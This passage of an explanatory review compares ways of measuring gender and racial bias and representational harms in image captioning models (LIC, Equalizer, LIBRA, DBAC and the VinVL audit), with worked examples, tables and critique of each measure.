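The directional formula still counts labels, so "making dinner" and "not cooking" remain a problem.

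### How LIC works

Tianlu Wang and colleagues had a classifier guess people's gender from object labels. They call the gender information it picks up leakage, and measure it by how often the classifier is right. With the labels people had assigned to COCO images, it was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing. This approach doesn't depend on counting any particular word.

LIC applies the same idea to captions:

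1. Hide the gendered words in the model's captions. The list runs from "woman" and "he" to "waitress", "cowboy" and "pregnant".
2. Train a classifier to guess the gender in the image's label from the words that remain, using equal numbers of men and women.
3. Test the classifier on other captions. A correct guess scores the classifier's confidence in it, and a wrong guess scores zero. The average is the model's score.
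4. Repeat this with human captions, after blanking out every word that the model never uses. People have a larger vocabulary than captioning models, and Hirota and colleagues warn that comparing the two sets directly can underestimate amplification.
5. Subtract the human score from the model's score. If the result is above zero, the model has amplified the bias.

Here is an invented example with four photographs. The number after each correct guess is the classifier's confidence.

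| Person | Model's caption | Guess | Human caption | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | a ___ in a dress with an umbrella | right, 0.8 | a ___ crossing a wet street | right, 0.6 |
| Man | a ___ riding a skateboard | right, 0.7 | a ___ doing a trick on a ramp | right, 0.7 |
| Man | a ___ in a suit and tie | right, 0.9 | a ___ in a jacket making a call | right, 0.6 |
| Woman | a ___ throwing a ball | wrong, 0 | a ___ pitching in a park | wrong, 0 |

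The model's captions score (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0) / 4 = 0.60. The human captions score (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.475. LIC is 0.60 − 0.475 = 0.125, so the model has amplified the bias. The classifier got three out of four right on each set, so comparing accuracy alone would have shown no difference.

Weighting by confidence means that an overconfident classifier can raise the score even when captions contain no clue to gender. With such captions, an ideal classifier would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5 and would score 0.25, which Hirota and colleagues use as the mark of an unbiased model. A classifier that is right half the time with a confidence of 0.8 would score 0.40. The subtraction removes this effect only if the classifiers for the model's captions and the human captions are overconfident to the same degree.

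### Nine captioning models

Hirota and colleagues calculated LIC for nine models, using the gender labels that Dora Zhao and colleagues had collected for COCO. The table also gives their results on the older measures. The error rate is a percentage, and all other values are multiplied by 100. "Show and Tell+" had extra training on images of men and women, which makes it the right comparison for Equalizer.

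| Model | LIC | Gender errors | 2017 formula | Object → gender | Gender → object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | 3.7 | 14.3 | 4.25 | 3.05 | 0.09 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 5.1 | 7.3 | 1.14 | 3.53 | 0.15 |
| FC | 8.6 | 10.1 | 4.01 | 3.85 | 0.28 |
| Att2in | 7.6 | 4.1 | 0.32 | 3.60 | 0.29 |
| UpDn | 9.0 | 3.7 | 2.78 | 3.61 | 0.28 |
| Transformer | 8.7 | 3.6 | 1.22 | 3.25 | 0.12 |
| OSCAR | 9.2 | 1.4 | 1.52 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
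| Show and Tell+ | 7.2 | 12.9 | 6.07 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| Equalizer | 11.8 | 7.7 | 5.08 | 3.05 | 0.20 |

All nine models amplified bias, as measured by LIC. OSCAR made the fewest gender errors but had the highest LIC of any model except Equalizer. Show and Tell had the lowest LIC, even though it made the most gender errors. LIC tended to rise with the quality of a model's captions and fall with the size of its vocabulary, though both trends were weak.

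The most striking result is Equalizer's, which lowered gender errors but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8. Hirota and colleagues trained each classifier ten times, and the scores for a model's captions typically varied by about a point, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. The older measures give mixed results for Equalizer, which did better under the 2017 formula but worse on both directional scores. The rise in the object → gender score is odd because Equalizer should have reduced that effect.

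A likely reason for the higher LIC is that the gender word influences the words that follow it. Equalizer's added losses increase the model's confidence in "woman" but don't weaken the link between "woman" and dresses or umbrellas. In another example from Wang and Russakovsky, the standard model's caption was "a man and a baby elephant standing in the water" and Equalizer's was "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog".

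The classifier uses a sentence encoder to turn each caption into numbers. For these results, the encoder was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, trained from scratch. With a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT instead, Show and Tell's LIC fell to −0.8, so by this measure it no longer amplified bias. Show and Tell had the lowest score and Equalizer the highest with all three encoders that Hirota and colleagues tried.

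They also hid parts of the images to find the source of the bias. The score for OSCAR's captions, before subtracting the human score, was 48.5. It fell to 46.2 when they hid the object most strongly linked with gender, 39.7 when they hid the person, and 39.0 when they hid both. Since 39.0 is still far above 25, they concluded that the language model produces a large part of the bias.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. Human captions scored 39.3 on the same scale, so hiding the person removed essentially everything OSCAR had added. The rest of each picture was also still visible, and Meister and colleagues found that a classifier can often predict gender from COCO images with the people masked out. OSCAR's captions could therefore leak gender by describing the background.

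### LIBRA: repairing captions afterwards

*Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) presents LIBRA, a method meant to reduce two kinds of bias together. In the first, the surroundings influence the gender word, and in the second, the person's gender influences the other words. LIBRA leaves the captioning model unchanged and trains a second model to edit its captions.

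Training the editor required biased captions paired with better versions. Hirota and colleagues made these pairs by adding errors to human-written captions. They trained a classifier to predict gender from captions with the gendered words hidden, and used it to find captions whose remaining wording suggested the wrong gender. They then changed the gender word in those captions to match the rest, so a woman described in terms more typical of men became "a man".

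To make the wording itself more stereotyped, they hid 15% of a caption's words, leaving the gender words alone, and had the language model T5 fill the gaps. They kept the new caption only if it made the person's gender clearly easier to guess. Changing a woman's "dress" to a "suit", for example, failed this test. Some captions went through both processes, such as "A woman in the water trying to grab a frisbee", which became "A man in the air trying to grab a frisbee".

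During training, the editor received an image and a spoiled caption with a fifth of its words hidden, and learned to reproduce the original human-written caption. Because words were hidden, it could not just copy its input and had to use the image. After training, it can edit captions from any model. Unlike Equalizer, it needs no masks and no access to the captioning model's internals.

The table gives results for nine models before and after editing. The LIC scores are lower than in the previous table, apparently because this study used the fine-tuned BERT encoder.

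| Model | LIC | Gender errors (%) | 2017 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | 0.5 → −0.3 | 23.6 → 5.7 | 1.61 → −1.47 |
| Show, Attend and Tell | −0.3 → −1.4 | 9.1 → 3.9 | 0.92 → −0.48 |
| FC | 2.9 → −0.2 | 10.3 → 4.3 | 3.97 → −1.11 |
| Att2in | 1.1 → −0.3 | 5.4 → 4.6 | −1.01 → −3.39 |
| UpDn | 4.7 → 1.5 | 5.6 → 4.5 | 1.46 → −2.23 |
| Transformer | 5.4 → 2.3 | 6.9 → 5.0 | 0.09 → −0.26 |
| OSCAR | 2.4 → 0.3 | 3.0 → 4.6 | 1.78 → −1.95 |
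| ClipCap | 1.1 → −1.5 | 5.6 → 4.5 | 1.51 → −0.57 |
| GRIT | 3.1 → 0.7 | 3.5 → 4.1 | 3.05 → 1.57 |

LIC fell for every model. Hirota and colleagues also compared LIBRA with Equalizer on Show and Tell+. Equalizer raised LIC from 1.4 to 6.8, while LIBRA lowered it to 0.4. LIBRA also left fewer gender errors (5.1%, compared with 7.8% for Equalizer).

The error rates after editing are all between 3.9% and 5.7%, whatever they were before, so the editor seems to have its own error rate. Editing therefore greatly reduces gender errors for a weak captioning model but increases them for OSCAR and GRIT, which made the fewest before editing. In one photograph labelled "male", OSCAR's caption called a skateboarder a "man" and the editor changed the word to "girl". The person isn't visible enough to judge, so neither word is supported. Hirota and colleagues suspect that OSCAR's choice was based on the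 skateboard, since more than 90% of the people who appear with skateboards in COCO's training captions are men. They suggest training the editor to use "person" in such cases, but left that for later work.

Part of LIBRA's benefit comes just from having a second model check the picture. Hirota and colleagues trained another editor on captions with randomly replaced words. This editor cut Show and Tell's error rate from 23.6% to 7.7%, compared with 5.7% for LIBRA, and lowered UpDn's LIC from 4.7 to 2.2, compared with 1.5 for LIBRA. LIBRA's deliberately biased training examples mattered more on OSCAR, where the other editor lowered LIC only from 2.4 to 2.0, while LIBRA lowered it to 0.3.

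The LIC results also need some caution because LIBRA's training closely resembled the test. The classifier that selected the spoiled captions has the same design as the fine-tuned BERT classifier used for LIC. An editor that learns to undo wording one such classifier can exploit should score well with a similar one. Results also improved on the 2017 formula, which works quite differently, so the gain isn't only an effect of the test.

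Some of the edits raise doubts about what a lower score means. The editor changed "a little girl" to "a young girl" and "a short skirt" to "a tennis outfit", which seem sensible. It also changed "standing" to "posing" in a caption about a man in front of a white truck. COCO annotators use "posing" more often for women, so the change makes the man's gender harder to guess. All five annotators had described him, or the truck's driver, as standing.

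The caption's BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with the reference captions, fell from 79.6 to 47.5. Hirota and colleagues consider "posing" a valid description too, and blame the reference captions for the drop. They put more trust in CLIPScore, which compares a caption directly with the image. By that measure, editing improved the captions of six models and made those of the other three slightly worse. But *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that CLIPScore may reward gendered language even where it is inappropriate.

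### DBAC: which way the influence runs

In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) argue that LIC does not indicate the direction of the bias and that its results depend on the sentence encoder.

Suppose a model writes "a woman is holding a knife" too often. It may be adding knives to descriptions of women, or calling people women when the image contains a knife. Nair and colleagues would correct the first error with more training images of women holding other things, and the second with more images of men holding knives.

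LIC hides the gender word in a caption, has a classifier guess the gender from the remaining words, and checks that guess against the image's label, so a wrong gender word cannot raise the score by itself. Hirota and colleagues therefore use LIC to measure how gender influences the other words. A wrong gender word can still affect the score indirectly, though, by changing the words that follow it.

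Nair and colleagues' alternative is called DBAC, for Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning. For the influence of gender on objects, it starts like LIC, with a classifier that guesses gender from captions without gendered words. This gives an estimate of P(gender | caption). A directional measure needs the reverse, P(caption | gender), which Bayes' theorem supplies:

P(caption | gender) = P(gender | caption) × P(caption) / P(gender)

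Nobody can sensibly calculate the probability of a whole caption, so Nair and colleagues replace it with the frequency of the object word, such as "guitar". The bias in a set of captions is then

bias = classifier's performance × P(object word) / P(gender)

and DBAC compares the model's captions with the human ones:

DBAC = (model bias − human bias) / (model bias + human bias)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive number means the model has amplified the bias. To measure the influence of objects on gender, the procedure hides the object words and uses a classifier to predict the object.

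DBAC is meant to measure bias in the whole caption, so replacing the caption with its object word is a large simplification. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that DBAC may be too high or too low if the other words also carry bias. DBAC can also be nonzero when a model treats men and women alike, because P(gender) is the same for both sets of captions and cancels out, while the frequency of the object word does not. Suppose a model mentions guitars twice as often as people do, in captions of both men and women, and the classifier performs equally well on both sets. DBAC is then (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or 0.33.

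#### The tests

Nair and colleagues first checked whether DBAC picks up bias in words other than objects. They took human captions about beds, frisbees and umbrellas, with equal numbers of men and women for each object, and made only the verbs uneven between the genders. In the mildest version, 30 of the 50 men with beds were lying down and 20 were sitting, with the numbers reversed for women. In the strongest version, the split was 45 to 5.

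The directional formula from 2021 gave 0.50, meaning no bias, every time. So did *DPA* (2024), an earlier directional measure by the same three researchers, which also works on labels. As the verbs became more uneven, the bias score inside DBAC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, 0.80 and 0.89. These scores are close to the 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy that a classifier could reach from the verbs alone. LIC's scores for the same captions were also above 0.50, but they didn't rise steadily (0.65, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.72). This is good evidence that measures for captions have to cover more than objects, although each test used only 300 captions.

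In another test, BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, described images in which more and more of each person was covered up. This should make BLIP rely more on objects to choose a gender word. DBAC's object → gender score (multiplied by 100) rose from 10.0 to 33.4. Scores from the 2021 formula and *DPA* also rose at every step, so for gender this test doesn't show that DBAC is better than either. LIC fell from 11.3 to 0.1. Nair and colleagues count that as a failure, but LIC measures how much a caption's other words reveal the person's gender, so we would expect it to fall when the person is hidden.

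#### Does DBAC depend less on the encoder?

A more serious criticism is that LIC depends on the encoder. Nair and colleagues recalculated Equalizer's LIC with six encoders trained from scratch. On the scale of the earlier tables, the score was 4.1 with an LSTM and −4.6 with a simpler recurrent network. A developer could therefore report that the same captions amplify bias or reduce it, depending on the choice of encoder, which has nothing to do with captioning.

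They report that, on average, DBAC varied 84.5% less than LIC across these six encoders and 69.9% less across four pretrained ones. These percentages overstate DBAC's advantage because they come from the coefficient of variation, which divides the spread of the scores by their average, and LIC's average is often close to zero. For OSCAR, LIC's six small positive and negative scores nearly cancel out, which gives a coefficient of 32.5.

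DBAC scores also change sign between encoders trained from scratch and pretrained ones. Equalizer's object → gender score was between 14 and 35 with the encoders trained from scratch, and between −2.1 and −0.1 with the pretrained ones. Florence, a recent vision-language model, scored negative with all six encoders trained from scratch and positive with all four pretrained ones. This contradicts the claim that users can choose any encoder.

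The published scores also contain an error. BLIP's score with the LSTM is 9.98 in one table and −9.98 in another, and Att2in's sign is reversed in the same way.

Nair and colleagues' way of matching vocabularies is a clearer improvement. LIC blanks out words in the human captions that the model never uses, which can turn both "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" into "changing a ___". DBAC replaces each such word with the closest one in the model's vocabulary, for example "tire" with "wheel". This raised the LIC score of the human captions by an average of 4% or 6%, depending on the measure of closeness. If Hirota and colleagues' human scores of about 39 rose by the same proportion, LIC would fall by roughly two points. All nine models in the 2022 table would stay above zero, but Show and Tell's score of 3.7 would fall by about half.

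#### What DBAC found

Nair and colleagues applied DBAC to 13 captioning models, including three that were not trained on COCO's captions. The object → gender score was positive for eight of the 13. The gender → object score was negative for all of them, from −8.9 for Equalizer to −76.1 for the vision-language model LLaVA. Taken at face value, the negative scores mean that gender affects which objects are mentioned less in every model's captions than in those by human annotators, which is hard to reconcile with the LIC results of 2022. The scores may partly reflect how often the models name objects, because a model that names fewer objects than people do gets a lower score regardless of how it treats men and women.

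The two measures give partly consistent results for Equalizer. Equalizer's object → gender score was slightly lower than the original Show and Tell's (25.5 against 27.4), but its gender → object score was much higher (−8.9 against −43.7). Nair and colleagues conclude that Equalizer reduced one kind of bias and worsened the other. But Equalizer also had extra training on images of men and women, so a comparison with Show and Tell+ would have been fairer. Hirota and colleagues' earlier comparison did use Show and Tell+, so it is stronger evidence that Equalizer's added losses made the rest of the caption more stereotyped.

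### When the difference is in the photographs

LIC rests on the hypothesis that men and women would appear no differently in unbiased captions. Taken literally, this would count accurate captions as biased. Hirota and colleagues say that "a baseball player throwing a ball on a field" perpetuates a stereotype, because their classifier strongly associates it with men. But the caption is accurate if that is what the photograph shows. Most baseball players in COCO are men, so captions from any system that recognises baseball will contain information about gender.

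Subtracting the human score deals with part of this objection. Human-written captions of the same photographs mention baseball too, and LIC penalises a model only for leaking more than the human captions do. But this makes the annotators the standard, so if they call girls "little" and say that women are "posing", a model that copies them exactly gets an LIC of zero.

Wang and Russakovsky show that a model's bias score can depend heavily on the standard of comparison. They had a language model fill in pronouns and occupations in sentences, and measured how strongly the occupation affected the pronoun. Compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", the model amplified bias by 0.137. Compared with the actual shares of men and women in American occupations, the same answers gave −0.125. They argue that amplification is a suitable measure only where correct answers exist and the model is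 meant to match them. Captioning only partly meets this condition, because a photograph has many correct descriptions.

A model's captions can also leak more gender information than human captions while remaining accurate. If five annotators describe a man in a tie, perhaps two will mention the tie, because people notice different things. A captioning model that looks for the most probable sentence may mention ties every time. This reflects a stereotype if the model mentions men's ties but omits women's, but not if only the men are wearing ties. LIC can't distinguish these cases because its classifier never receives the image.

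For the same reason, a lower LIC can come from a less informative caption. For example, LIBRA changed "a man in a baseball uniform holding a glove" to "a man in a blue shirt holding a glove". The new wording is less typical of men, but a blind reader would no longer learn that he is dressed for baseball.

One response is to give the classifier the image as well as the caption, as ImageCaptioner² does. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) lists this method beside LIC. Nair and colleagues object that it assumes an image contains no gender bias once the person is masked. The results of Meister and colleagues contradict that assumption, so a high score could come from the photograph itself, even if the caption describes it fairly.

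## An attempt to measure five kinds of harm in captions

A bias score such as LIC or DBAC measures how closely a caption's words follow the person's gender, but doesn't identify what harm this does or to whom. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang and colleagues criticized earlier captioning research for using "bias" to describe very different problems without naming the harm. They instead named five harms and developed several ways to measure each. They tested these measures on VinVL, which then led the COCO captioning rankings, but stressed that they were developing the measures, not auditing VinVL.

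All five are representational harms, which come from how a system portrays a social group. Researchers contrast them with allocational harms, such as denying people jobs or loans. Wang and colleagues considered only harms to the people in the photograph, though a caption could also harm its readers.

### The five harms

The list comes from research on image tagging, in which a system attaches separate words such as "person" and "street" to a picture. Wang and colleagues took it from an early version of *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, which Katzman, Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Most of the examples below are from tagging.

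- **Denying people the opportunity to self-identify.** The system puts someone in an identity category without their consent. Calling a stranger "a woman" does this even if she would agree.
- **Reifying social groups.** The system treats a group as a natural kind that anyone can recognise by sight, for example by assuming that everyone with long hair is a woman.
- **Stereotyping.** The system repeats an oversimplified belief that helps keep a group in a lower position, such as tagging female doctors "nurse".
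- **Erasing.** The system fails to recognise people, attributes or objects associated with a group, for example by leaving the tag "person" off pictures of people in hijabs.
- **Demeaning.** The system portrays a group as deserving less respect, for example by tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume".

One word can cause several of these harms at once. A system that calls a non-binary person "a man" assigns them an identity and treats gender as something visible. Katzman and colleagues also count misgendering as potentially demeaning, and they consider a system with only two gender categories to erase everyone outside them.

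The categories have changed since 2022. The published version of Katzman and colleagues' paper lists four representational harms and treats the denial of self-identification separately, because it affects particular individuals and not the standing of a group. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) also lists four, but includes the denial of self-identification and drops reification. The definition of erasure is the least settled. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) uses "erasure" for describing a group in terms that belong to a dominant group, but not for leaving the group out altogether. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) compares the definitions in earlier work, one of which covers any lack of adequate representation, intentional or not. An auditor has to choose a definition before counting erasures, and the count will depend on that choice.

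### Why a caption is harder to check than a tag

An auditor can remove slurs from a tagging system's fixed list of tags before the system processes any images. Nobody can do this for captioning systems, because their vocabulary is open. Even a list of harmless words would not be enough, because an ordinary word can be demeaning in context, as when a caption calls a Black man a "boy".

Captions also leave out most of what is in a picture, and the choice of what to mention is subjective. Wang and colleagues give the example of a system that mentions a paintbrush only when the person holding it has light skin.

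The grammar of a caption also links adjectives and verbs to particular people. For a photograph of a man and a woman in a kitchen, the tags "man", "woman" and "cooking" don't indicate who is cooking, but a sentence usually does. A captioning system can therefore use some of these words mostly for women and others mostly for men.

Nor is there a single correct caption to compare with, so a caption that matches none of COCO's five may still be fine.

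An auditor who is sure that something is wrong may still not know the cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. The photographs may be unbalanced, or the annotators may have guessed. The vision part of the system may detect an object only when a man is holding it, or the language part may add words that usually follow "a woman".

### Four stages

To trace a fault to its source, Wang and colleagues compared four descriptions of each image:

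1. Human labels, which list as fully as possible what is in the image.
2. Machine labels, the list that VinVL's vision model passes to its language model.
3. Human captions.
4. Machine captions.

They used 17,360 images from COCO that also belong to Visual Genome, a dataset in which people labelled objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. For gender and skin tone, they used the labels that Dora Zhao and colleagues had collected for the largest person in each image. They also used 14,560 images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images with captions taken from alt-text, the description that a website can attach to an image. The quality of these captions varies widely. Because this dataset has no human labels, they had to use its human-written captions as the standard.

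Suppose the human labels for a photograph include a woman and a tie, and VinVL's caption is "a woman in a suit". If the machine labels include the tie, the vision model detected it, so the omission must come from the language model or the captions it learned from. If the machine labels lack the tie, the vision model is the more likely source of the error. If the human captions mention the tie, the annotators of this photograph did not cause the omission.

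The reasoning depends on how closely each stage approximates the truth. Wang and colleagues admit that Dora Zhao and colleagues' labels may not match how people identify, and that by using them they may have mislabelled or erased some people. The second stage also depends on the captioning system's design. If a system doesn't produce a list of labels along the way, Wang and colleagues suggest taking labels from its vision model, but this works only if developers trained that model to output labels.

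### From sentences to dictionary senses

Labels and captions are hard to compare directly, so Wang and colleagues converted the captions into scene graphs. A program called a parser breaks each sentence into objects, attributes of objects, and relationships between objects. An invented caption, "a young woman holds a red umbrella", gives:

- objects: (woman), (umbrella)
- attributes: (woman, young), (umbrella, red)
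- relationship: (woman, hold, umbrella)

For COCO, Wang and colleagues merged the graphs of each image's five human captions into one. The graphs record who is doing what, which a bag of words would lose. They omit fluency and dialect, which the researchers thought mattered less for these harms.

Wang and colleagues next replaced each word with a sense from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words with the same meaning. "Big" and "large" share a sense, so the comparison treats them as the same. But "big" has 17 other senses, and a program has to choose one. They always used the most common sense that fitted the part of speech, so "controller" in a caption about a video game was treated as meaning an accountant.

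WordNet also arranges senses from general to specific, with "fork" under "utensil". This hierarchy can be odd too, with "couple" under "group" and "street" under "road". A program may therefore rate a caption with "street" as more specific than a label with "road", when both refer to the same street.

Someone who reads the results can see these mistakes, but gaps in the dictionary are harder to spot. WordNet has no entry for "non-binary" or "genderqueer", so a search that relies on it finds no captions about non-binary people, however many there are. Any list of words for social groups has the same weakness, because people keep changing the words they use for themselves. Later audits have often used language models as judges instead of word lists.

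### Words with nothing in the picture to support them

Wang and colleagues' first measure of stereotyping looks for words that shouldn't be in the caption. If a system mentions a gun that isn't there in a picture of a Black man, the gun probably came from a stereotype. They counted a word as a possible case if it met one of three conditions:

- It describes something nobody can see, such as a person's occupation or relationship to someone else.
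- It is more specific than the human label, such as "apple" where the label is only "fruit".
- It names something visible in principle that the human labels don't include. Wang and colleagues call this a hallucination.

At least one such word appeared in 11,328 (65%) of the 17,360 machine captions for COCO. Hallucinations made up 68% of the cases, invisible properties 23% and excessive detail 9%. For Conceptual Captions, 11,539 (79%) of the 14,560 captions contained at least one such word.

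Wang and colleagues call these figures overinclusive upper bounds, so they shouldn't be read as estimates of how often VinVL stereotypes people. If the person labelling an image left out a bench, a caption that mentions the bench counts as a hallucination, and many cases of excessive detail involved words like "couple" and "street". The figure for Conceptual Captions is probably higher for a similar reason. Captions there were checked against one piece of alt-text, which leaves out most of what the picture contains, so an accurate caption can easily mention something the alt-text doesn't.

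To find the real stereotypes in this pile, they scored each word sense by how strongly it goes with a social group:

score = P(group and word sense together) − P(group) × P(word sense)

The second term is the value expected by chance. The researchers kept words that scored above 0.005 for at least one group and ranked them by how often the system wrongly added them, with the most frequent first. A person then had to read the captions and judge them.

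Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 captions are about men, and that 40 mention a tie, 38 of them in captions about men. The score for men is 0.038 − 0.7 × 0.040 = 0.010, so the filter keeps "tie". Now suppose that an insult appears in six of the 300 captions about women and in none about men. The score for women is 0.006 − 0.3 × 0.006 = 0.0042, so the filter discards the insult. At these proportions, the filter keeps a word used only for women if it appears in more than seven captions per 1,000, while a word used only for men has to appear in about 17. The filter works for common stereotypes but can discard a rare word that does more harm.

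Wang and colleagues print some of the highest-ranked captions but don't report how many of the 11,328 reflected a stereotype. An auditor can therefore use the 65% to decide where to start reading, but can learn very little about VinVL from it.

### Objects that go unmentioned

Wang and colleagues' second measure covers correct captions and addresses the paintbrush problem. For each of the 500 most common object types, they collected the images containing the object and noted whether each machine caption mentioned it. They then tested whether the gender of the largest person in the image helped predict the mention.

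A large tie in the middle of a picture is more worth mentioning than a small one at the edge. To account for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model with 1,000 features for the size and position of every type of object, plus one for gender. They repeated the fit on up to 1,000 random samples of the images and checked whether the 95% confidence interval for the effect of gender excluded zero.

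It did so for 23 types of object, and for 20 in the case of skin tone. Captions mentioned ties less often when the largest person in the image was labelled female, and dresses less often when that person was labelled male.

A count of 23 is about what chance alone would produce. At the 95% level, roughly one test in 20 comes out positive when there is no effect, or about 25 out of 500. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues skipped any type of object that VinVL mentioned nearly always or nearly never, so they may have run fewer than 500 tests. Still, the total is poor evidence that VinVL treats men and women differently across objects in general.

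Among the individual results, ties and dresses are where we would expect an effect, and the example images help to explain it. The unmentioned dresses are worn by people in the background of pictures with a man in front, whereas the unmentioned ties are worn by women in the foreground. Wang and colleagues think leaving out the dresses may be right. Unlike LIC, this measure starts from images that contain a tie, so it can distinguish a tie the caption left out from the absence of a tie in the image.

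### Demeaning words and known slights

Wang and colleagues' simplest measure of demeaning language is a word list that combines WordNet's offensive terms for people with judgmental adjectives collected by van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen. Because a word can have both innocent and insulting senses, they counted in three ways. The lower bound includes a word only if all its senses are on the list, the estimate includes it if its most common sense is, and the upper bound includes it if any sense is. "Cow" usually means an animal but can also insult a woman. If both senses are in the dictionary and the insult is on the list, every caption that mentions a cow adds to the upper bound.

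A second measure counts four slights that depend on who is in the picture: calling a Black man a boy, calling a woman a girl, wrongly mentioning a weapon in a picture of a Black person, and calling a Black person an animal. A third counts "female" used as a noun, as in "the female walked into the room", which reduces a person to one attribute. The table shows how many captions each measure flagged.

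| Captions | Demeaning words: lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound | Four slights | "Female" as a noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, machine | 0 | 0 | 977 | 27 | 0 |
| COCO, human | 13 | 58 | 2,492 | 178 | 33 |
| Conceptual Captions, machine | 7 | 28 | 613 | 45 | 2 |
| Conceptual Captions, human | 11 | 37 | 662 | not measured | 9 |

The gap between 0 and 977 comes entirely from uncertainty about which sense each word has, most of which a person would resolve at a glance. The estimates also need checking. One of the 28 machine captions counted for Conceptual Captions describes "a crazy clown holding a blank sign" and may be about an actual clown. There was also an error in the search for "female", where the program that identifies parts of speech labeled an adjective as a noun.

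The list of four slights is more useful than a general list of bad words because it takes history into account. Calling a white man "boy" does not carry the same meaning as calling a Black man "boy". In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Angelina Wang (2025) criticises fairness research for measuring racism in the same way as sexism, ableism and ageism. However, somebody has to know about each slight beforehand, and Wang and colleagues chose four that were already notorious.

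Most of the recorded slights were captions that called women girls. That may reflect the images as much as the system, since COCO has far fewer pictures of Black people than of women. The counts are also totals, not rates, so a low number for a slight against Black men could just mean that few of the images VinVL captioned showed Black men.

The last measure of demeaning treatment is whether the caption mentions the person at all. Wang and colleagues checked this in COCO images where people fill more than a tenth of the frame. VinVL left people with darker skin out of its captions more often than people with lighter skin, by 1.13 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.57 points. The gap was 0.22 points in the machine labels and 0.03 in the human captions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the system may be amplifying a harm, since the gap is largest at the end of the process, but the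 evidence is weak because none of the three gaps is statistically significant. The human captions also have an advantage, because a person counts as mentioned if any of five annotators mentioned them.

The same measure went wrong on Conceptual Captions, where the human caption was the standard. One caption contained "pop", which the program counted as a word for father, so VinVL appeared to have left out a man when there was none. Another caption mentioned the person who had posted the picture, who wasn't in it. A third image was an abstract painting, which one viewer might describe as including a person and another might not.

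### Why the machine looked better than people

VinVL did better than the human captions on every count in the table that covers both. For COCO, this is partly because Wang and colleagues pooled five human captions for each photograph but used only one from VinVL, so the annotators had five chances to say something offensive. If the 178 slights are photographs with at least one offending caption, picking one human caption per photograph would give between 36 and 178. VinVL's count of 27 is still lower, but perhaps not by much.

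Conceptual Captions has only one human caption per image, which makes the comparison fairer. VinVL still does better than the human captions there. Demeaning words appear in 28 of its captions and 37 of the human ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The word "female" appears in 2 of its captions and 9 of the human ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to VinVL's captions being less varied than people's. Systems like it give many different pictures the same caption, such as "A person playing tennis." An insult is rarely the most probable word if only one annotator in a thousand would use it. A slight that annotators use all the time is more likely to appear in a caption, which fits with "girl" being the most frequent of the four.

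So a system may produce few demeaning words because its captions are dull. If a developer then trained it to write more varied captions, as captioning researchers were already trying to do, the count of demeaning words could rise even if the system still connected words with groups in the same way.

### Measuring the other three harms

The paper concentrates on stereotyping and demeaning because some of the techniques for measuring them are unique to captions. Wang and colleagues moved the other three harms to an online supplement because the techniques for measuring those resemble ones already used for tagging and object detection. Katzman and colleagues describe such techniques.

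One test for reification is to change a person's appearance and see whether the gender tag changes too. Another warning sign is a system that appears to assign gender perfectly, because nobody can do that from a photograph. A perfect score means that the test equates gender with appearance. This conflicts with research on gender errors, where the goal is an error rate of zero. By Katzman and colleagues' reasoning, a system that reached zero by giving everyone the same gender as the annotators did would be a clear case of reification.

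Erasure could occur when a system names dishes from richer countries but calls dishes from poorer ones "food", or when it no longer tags a "person" after a tester adds an assistive device to the picture. Averages are of little use for small groups. One earlier paper covered in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* recommends setting majorities aside and checking whether the output covers the group at all.

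Denying self-identification is the easiest of the three to count in captions. Every gendered word for a stranger counts as an instance, whether or not the word is correct, so the reveal rate would be an adequate measure.

Reducing one of these harms can increase another. If a system stops using words for social groups, it no longer assigns gender based on appearance. But Katzman and colleagues give the example of a picture of women marching for the vote tagged "people", "walking" and "street". These tags are accurate but omit the reason for the march. They think the right choice depends partly on the use. A social media company might remove certain tags to avoid insulting anyone, while the developers of a system for blind users might decide that erasing a group is worse than an occasional wrong tag.

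Filtering captions with a word list creates the same conflict. Wang and colleagues point out that some words are insults when outsiders use them but ordinary names within a community, so a filter that deletes them everywhere also deletes words the community uses to describe itself.

### Several measures and no pass mark

Wang and colleagues conclude that several imperfect measures of a harm are better than one, since each captures a different part of it. Katzman and colleagues reach a similar view from a survey of fairness tests for image tagging. They sort the tests into five kinds: those that look for forbidden words, those that compare how often words appear with each group, those that compare accuracy between groups, those that alter the image, and those that examine the inside of the model. Any kind can be used for any of the harms, and none is definitive.

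The best argument for using the measures together is that a developer could easily beat any one of them alone. A system that wrote "A person playing tennis" for every tennis photograph would use no demeaning words and make few unsupported additions. Only the measures of what captions leave out would show a problem. Similarly, Equalizer's error rate made it look successful until other researchers examined the rest of the sentence.

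One objection to these measurements is that they don't tell an auditor whether the system is acceptable. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems built on language models. One described running a published test and having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Several others had the same difficulty. Some also gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. The interviews weren't about captions, and 12 people are too few to show how common the problem is, but an auditor given an upper bound of 65% would surely have the same difficulty deciding whether it was acceptable.

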